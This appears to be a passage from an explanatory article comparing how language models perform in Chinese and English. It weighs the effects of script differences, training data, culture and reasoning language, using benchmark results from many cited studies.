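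A small comparison with people by Cao and colleagues also suggests that Cantonese is harder for models than traditional characters are. On 100 questions about Hong Kong, 24 local people scored 55.9% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 56.2% when the questions were in standard written Chinese. On the Cantonese questions, the people scored 63.4% and the model 59.2%.

### When a test uses only simplified characters

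In a test written only in simplified characters, the model never has to treat 書 and 书 as the same word, so the existence of two scripts cannot directly cause its mistakes. This applies to Anthropic's figures for Claude, which are for simplified Chinese.

Having two scripts could still lower the score indirectly by dividing the Chinese text that a model learns from. If a model's training text had the same mix as the HPLT collection, about 11% of its Chinese would be in traditional characters. Even if none of that text helped the model understand simplified Chinese, it would still have the other 89% to learn from.

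Most scores changed by less than 2 points when exam questions switched scripts. If models learned each script separately, they should do much worse in traditional characters, which make up only 11% of the text. Models must therefore transfer most of what they learn between the scripts, and dividing the text between them probably lowers scores in simplified Chinese very little.

The choice of script can also affect a model's score indirectly, through how answers are marked. If a model answers 廣州 ("Guangzhou") and the answer key has 广州, a program that requires an exact match will mark the answer wrong. Converting both to the same script before comparing them would prevent this, and the problem does not arise when the answer is a number or a letter.

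Merged characters such as 发 could cause mistakes in a test written entirely in simplified characters, but the cause would be ambiguity rather than the existence of two scripts. Researchers could measure this effect by carefully converting simplified questions to traditional characters. If scores rose on questions with merged characters but not on questions whose characters had only changed shape, the ambiguity created by simplification would be a likely cause.

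## Do training data and culture explain the differences better than the language does?

Training data probably explains more of the performance gap than the Chinese language itself does. On the same questions, some models do better in Chinese and others in English, and Chinese-developed models tend to be relatively strong in Mandarin. Knowledge of China matters on some tests, but it has little to do with arithmetic or logic. Chinese could still be somewhat harder for a model to learn, and training on enough Chinese text might hide that difficulty.

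### A gap that changes direction

GLM-5.1 did better in Chinese than in English on one XLGoBench puzzle, and so did Claude Opus 4.6 on BrainBench. If ambiguous words or missing spaces were enough to make Chinese harder than English, every model would do worse in Chinese on the same questions. Something that differs between models must therefore help determine which language a model does better in, and training text is the obvious candidate.

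One version of *MGSM-Pro* gives a fuller comparison. It changes the numbers in 248 arithmetic problems and adds an irrelevant sentence to each. Every model answered five variants of each problem, or 1,240 questions per language:

| Model | English | Chinese | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 90.7% | 83.9% | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.6% | 72.3% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.6% | 76.8% | 2.8 |
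| GPT-OSS 120B | 92.1% | 89.7% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.0% | 79.0% | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.4% | 88.5% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 89.7% | 88.1% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 93.2% | 93.5% | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 88.4% | −0.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 86.5% | 88.1% | −1.6 |

The leads in Chinese are small enough that chance could explain them. Gemini 3.0 Pro's is about four questions and Qwen 3 32B's is about 20. Chance is a less likely explanation for the contrast between the two Qwen models, whose gaps between Chinese and English differ by 8.4 points. They come from the same company and answered the same questions in the same translation, so neither Chinese grammar nor a bad translation can account for that difference alone.

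The argument has a limit, though. It shows that the language does not determine the gap by itself, but the language could still contribute. Suppose that a model needs twice as much Chinese text as English text to become equally good at both. These three invented models would then have gaps in different directions:

| Model | English text | Chinese text | English text with the same effect as the Chinese | Better language |
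|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 units | 2 units | 1 unit | English |
| B | 4 units | 8 units | 4 units | Neither |
| C | 2 units | 8 units | 4 units | Chinese |

Chinese is harder for all three models to learn, but model C is better at it. The linguistic and training-data explanations can therefore both be true. To separate them, researchers would have to train models on Chinese and English text of equal amount and quality, then test whether the models still did worse in Chinese.

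Comparisons of existing models cannot replace that experiment, because developers disclose little about their training text. For example, the developers of InternLM2, a Chinese model, report that Chinese and English web pages together made up 86.46% of its training text, but a reader also needs to know how much was in each language.

More text generally helps. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested whether models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones in 101 languages. Models that had not been trained to follow instructions averaged 65.3% in the languages with the least web text and 97.9% in those with the most, where guessing would score 50%. But the test covers agreement, such as "she runs" rather than "she run", which Chinese verbs do not have. The gains also shrink as text becomes plentiful. Accuracy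 was already 93.9% in the group with the second-most text, so a shortage of text would probably matter less for Chinese than for a language with very little.

### Chinese-developed and Western models

If training data matters, models from Chinese companies should be relatively better at Chinese. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2026) compared six Chinese-developed and four Western models on 21 language varieties. All ten models had downloadable weights and 7 to 9 billion parameters.

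One test measured how well each model predicted 997 sentences in English and in professional translations. A model assigns a probability to a text, and the negative logarithm of that probability shows how unexpected the text was. The researchers divided the English figure by the figure for the translation:

information parity = −log P(English text) / −log P(translation)

If the English text scores 100 and the Chinese translation scores 125, information parity is 0.8. A higher value means the model predicts the translation better relative to the English.

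The Chinese-developed and Western models were strong and weak in mostly the same languages. The two groups' average scores correlated at 0.93 on information parity and 0.99 on a reading test. Mandarin was the exception. All the Chinese-developed models had higher information parity in simplified Chinese than the Western ones, and as a group they also did better on the Mandarin reading questions.

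Chinese models had an advantage in Mandarin but not in Tibetan or Uyghur, which are also spoken in China. This is consistent with extra training on Mandarin text. But more Chinese text does not guarantee a higher score, since Google's Gemma 2 consistently did best on the reading test. The models were small, and both tests were originally written in English.

A test with more varied tasks suggests that part of the Chinese-developed models' advantage is subject knowledge. Li, Jiang and Liu (2025), in *AI Development and Innovation*, ranked 16 models in English and 14 in Chinese on language tasks, school and university subjects, and safety. The models date from the first half of 2024 or earlier. Baidu's Ernie-Bot 4 ranked fifth in English and first in Chinese, while GPT-4 Turbo ranked first in English and second in Chinese.

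The Chinese and English questions differed, so only the rankings are comparable. Ernie-Bot 4 led in Chinese mainly because of the subject tests, which drew on Chinese entrance examinations, university examinations and CMMLU. Human judges gave GPT-4 Turbo the highest marks on the Chinese language tasks. Three GPT models ranked highest in role-playing and similar tasks, which require a good command of tone and social context. Ernie-Bot 4 may have learned more of what Chinese students study without being better at Chinese.

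### Which models reason better in Chinese?

*A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) seems to give a clear example of models differing in which language they handle better. It reports that Qwen and Llama models generally did better on syllogisms in Chinese, while Gemma models did better in English. However, the result depends heavily on what counts as a right answer.

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, for example:

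- All hairy animals are mammals.
- All unicorns are hairy animals.
- Therefore, some unicorns are mammals.

This is valid in traditional logic, where "all unicorns" implies that unicorns exist, but not in modern logic, where the premises can be true even if there are no unicorns. All 24 forms of syllogism in the study are valid in traditional logic, and 15 are valid in modern logic. The team combined each form with 200 sets of concepts in both languages, which gave 9,600 syllogisms.

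These are averages over concepts that exist and concepts that do not:

| Model | Traditional, English | Traditional, Chinese | Modern, English | Modern, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1% | 95.4% | 67.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 62.6% | 67.0% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8% | 69.2% | 54.4% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.1% | 97.0% | 63.2% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.9% | 86.2% | 63.7% | 63.5% |
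| Gemma 3 12B | 93.0% | 98.8% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.1% | 87.7% | 85.5% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Every syllogism in the set is valid in traditional logic, so a model that always answers "valid" scores 100% by that standard and 62.5% by the modern one. The smallest Qwen3 model almost always answered "valid". Qwen3-8B's 9-point lead in Chinese therefore means only that it accepted more conclusions in Chinese. By the modern standard, it did about equally well in both languages.

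Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepted more conclusions in Chinese, so it scored better in Chinese by the traditional standard and worse by the modern one. Model size also affected which language had the better results. By the traditional standard, Llama 3 8B did better in Chinese and Llama 3.3 70B did better in English, while Gemma 3 4B did better in English and Gemma 3 12B did better in Chinese.

Zang and colleagues attribute the differences to patterns in each language's training text. But Meta trained Llama mainly on English, so a simple count of training text would not predict that its 8B model scores 20 points higher in Chinese. A greater tendency to answer "valid" in Chinese fits that result better than stronger reasoning does. The study still supports the narrower claim that the effect of switching languages varies with the model. GPT-5's perfect modern scores show that nothing in the Chinese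 sentences made these problems unsolvable.

### Does English training interfere with Chinese?

Most training mixtures contain a lot of English, which could help a model's Chinese by teaching the model facts and reasoning, or harm it by teaching the model the wrong habits. In *Curse of bilinguality*, Zhou and Matusevych (2025) looked for harm by comparing four models trained on Chinese with four trained on Chinese and English, all of which are now old.

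The test used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail. For example, 她们是飞行员还是制片人？ ("Are they pilots or producers?") is grammatical, but adding the particle 吗 at the end makes it ungrammatical, because 吗 belongs in yes-or-no questions. A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. On this task, three of the Chinese-only models scored between 85.8% and 94.6%, and the fourth scored 10.0%. The bilingual models scored between 6.5% and 64.0%.

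Of these 55 tasks, the Chinese-only models did consistently better on 12 and the bilingual models on four. Zhou and Matusevych interpret this as evidence that English often interferes with Chinese.

The count is weaker evidence than it looks. In at least five of the 12 tasks, both sentences are grammatical. In one, the model chooses between a female team member attacking "her" and attacking "him", so a higher score shows a preference for one pronoun rather than better Chinese. The count also depends on how "consistently" is defined. In nine of the 12 tasks, the researchers disregarded low scores from one Chinese-only model, PanGu. If all four models in one group must beat all four in the other, the Chinese-only models win three tasks and the bilingual models win four.

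The models also differed in size, from 0.11 to 14 billion parameters, and in design and training methods. The Chinese-only models were mostly smaller, which makes their wins more impressive, but differences in design or training could have produced those wins. The experiment shows that English text does not automatically improve a model's Chinese grammar, but not whether English text harms it.

*BabyBabelLM* (2025) made a cleaner comparison by adding English to the training text of small models in various languages. The models' scores on grammatical agreement hardly changed. Like Chen and Jumelet's test, this result provides little evidence about Chinese grammar in particular, but it gives no sign that English generally interferes with other languages.

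### Knowing about China and understanding Chinese

A model can fail a question about Chinese law because it misread the Chinese or because it never learned the law. Asking the same question in both languages helps to tell these apart:

| English version | Chinese version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The model does not know the answer |
| Right | Wrong | It knows the answer but has trouble reading or recalling it in Chinese |
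| Wrong | Right | It learned the answer from Chinese text and cannot readily use it in English |

The Chinese and English versions of a question must have the same correct answer. A model might reasonably take 法定结婚年龄是多少岁？ ("What is the legal age of marriage?") to be about mainland China because it is in Chinese, and the age there is 22 for men and 20 for women. The model might answer 18 to the English version. Naming the country in both versions would avoid the problem.

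In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context* (2025), Yao, Duan and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on 600 multiple-choice questions in Chinese from China's medical licensing examination. The Chinese-developed Baichuan3 scored 86.7%, GPT-4o 83.8% and Llama 3 70B 48.0%. The pass mark was 60%.

GPT-4o got 17 fewer questions right than Baichuan3 on the Chinese examination. When the examination was translated into English, GPT-4o's score fell by another 17 questions, to 81.0%. The researchers suspect translation errors, although a bilingual scholar had checked the text. Even so, translation should have helped if GPT-4o was struggling with Chinese, and the result gives no sign that it was. A difference in medical training text is a more plausible reason for Baichuan3's small lead.

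Llama's low score must partly reflect something other than its grasp of Chinese, perhaps how it responded to the prompt. The paper suggests that Llama had trouble understanding Chinese, but it scored 74% on 100 new Chinese questions that doctors wrote in the same style. Its score on the original examination also improved when the prompt included three worked examples.

The Chinese-developed models did not always do better on questions about local knowledge either. GPT-4o scored highest of the seven models on policy and ethics, the part of the examination where national differences should matter most. But that part had only 28 questions, so each answer was worth 3.6 points.

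Tests on *xiehouyu*, traditional two-part sayings whose first half hints at the second, give stronger evidence that Chinese-developed models have seen more Chinese text. For example, "a nephew carrying a lantern" leads to 照舅 ("lighting the way for his uncle"), which sounds like 照旧 ("as before"). *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026) tested models on existing sayings and newly invented ones. On its measure of memorisation, based on differences in accuracy between sets of sayings, leading Chinese-developed models averaged 23.6 points, while English-centred ones scored below 10. The paper attributes this to more Chinese training text. A model that remembers a saying does not have to solve the pun, so a high score on well-known sayings may be weak evidence that it understands Chinese.

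The pattern did not hold in a broader test of culture. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked models about customs, etiquette and daily life in 30 countries and regions. Chinese-developed models scored 2.6 points lower than the others on the questions about East Asia. This does not show that they knew less about China itself, because East Asia includes more than China, but a developer's location is evidently a poor predictor of what its models know.

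Culture is therefore a good explanation for some gaps between different Chinese and English tests, and for the source-language effect on some translated tests. It cannot explain much of the gap on XLGoBench, because those puzzles are about numbered rooms and people with codes for names.

### The language a model reasons in

Models that write out their reasoning often do so in English even when the question is in Chinese. According to *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026), current reasoning models with downloadable weights reason overwhelmingly in English, then answer in the user's language.

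Chinese is a partial exception. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that most models reasoned in English about translated competition mathematics, but some Qwen3 models reasoned partly in Chinese. In *HealMed* (2026), the Chinese medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B reasoned mainly in Chinese in all 15 Chinese answers examined. It reasoned in English in all seven Thai answers that included its reasoning.

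How much the Chinese language itself could hinder a model depends on which language the model reasons in. If it reads a Chinese question and then works in English, omitted words and ambiguous characters can mislead it only while it reads. A model that also reasons in Chinese could face these difficulties at every step.

To compare the two, Tam and colleagues started each model's reasoning with a short phrase in the language they wanted, such as "Okay" for English. The model usually continued in that language. These are the scores of four models on 500 mathematics problems that Google Translate had put into Chinese:

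| Model | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese | Advantage of English in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 78.8% | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 91.4% | 89.4% | 2.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.4% | 90.6% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.4% | 89.8% | −1.4 |
| Average | 87.7% | 85.9% | 1.9 |

Reasoning in Chinese lowered scores only slightly, and the model based on Llama accounts for most of the drop. Without that model, the average loss falls to 0.8 points. Average losses were much larger in other languages, at 15.5 points in Spanish and 18.5 in Japanese. Similarity to English does not explain this pattern, because Spanish is closer to English than Chinese is and uses the same alphabet. Training explains it more easily, since three of the four models are based on Qwen, whose developers trained it on a large amount of Chinese text.

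The same team's results on a selection of MMLU subjects help to separate reading from reasoning:

| Question | Reasoning | Average score of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 83.0% |
| Chinese | English | 83.1% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 80.2% |

When the models reasoned in English, they did as well on the Chinese questions as on the English ones. The gap appeared only when they reasoned in Chinese. On this test, reading Chinese seems to have barely lowered the models' scores.

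Other evidence suggests that reading comprehension plays a larger role. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) cites work that traces much of the gap between languages to models misunderstanding the question before they start to reason. In MGSM-Pro, GPT-5.4 classified two models' mistakes on problems with changed numbers. DeepSeek V3 misunderstood the language in 4.0% of its Chinese answers and 1.2% of its English ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 5.2% and 0.8%. Logic errors were also more common in Chinese, by more than 3 percentage points for both models, but arithmetic errors were not consistently more common. Some of the misunderstandings may have come from imperfect translations. MMLU's answer options may help a model recover from a slight misreading.

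Newer models may do no worse on simple problems when they reason in Chinese. In MGSM-Pro, DeepSeek V3 scored 89.9% on the Chinese problems when told to reason in English and 90.3% when told to reason in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 78.0% and 79.3%. Reasoning in English gave neither model a significant advantage on these problems, although it did on problems in several African languages.

Other studies report larger losses in accuracy, but these are mostly averages over many languages. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on competition mathematics in 11 languages. Starting the model's reasoning with a sentence in the requested language raised the share of answers that used that language from 46% to 98%, but lowered accuracy from 26% to 17%.

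Chinese probably contributed little to that fall. Given a Chinese question and an ordinary instruction to think in Chinese, the model already did about 91% of its reasoning in Chinese. It even tended to think in Chinese when told to think in Japanese. Qi and colleagues point out that English and Chinese were the most common languages in its training data.

If models score lower when reasoning in the user's language because of how they were trained, further training should reduce the gap. In *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, making Qwen3-4B reason in the user's language lowered its score by 2.17 points on average. After further training, the model chose the user's language about 90% of the time without being forced to, and scored 1.23 points higher than the original model did when it could reason in any language. But *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that models rewarded for reasoning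 in English still outscored those rewarded for using the language of the question, by 6.6 points when training covered several languages. These averages don't show the effect for Chinese alone.

The Layer Swap study trained one model to reason in English and others to reason in particular languages, then copied some of the English model's middle layers into the others. This closed 83–89% of the remaining gap between native and English reasoning for French and German, but only 27% for Chinese. Skills learned in English may transfer less easily to Chinese than to closely related languages. That would be an effect of the language, but it would depend on the model having learned to reason mainly in English.
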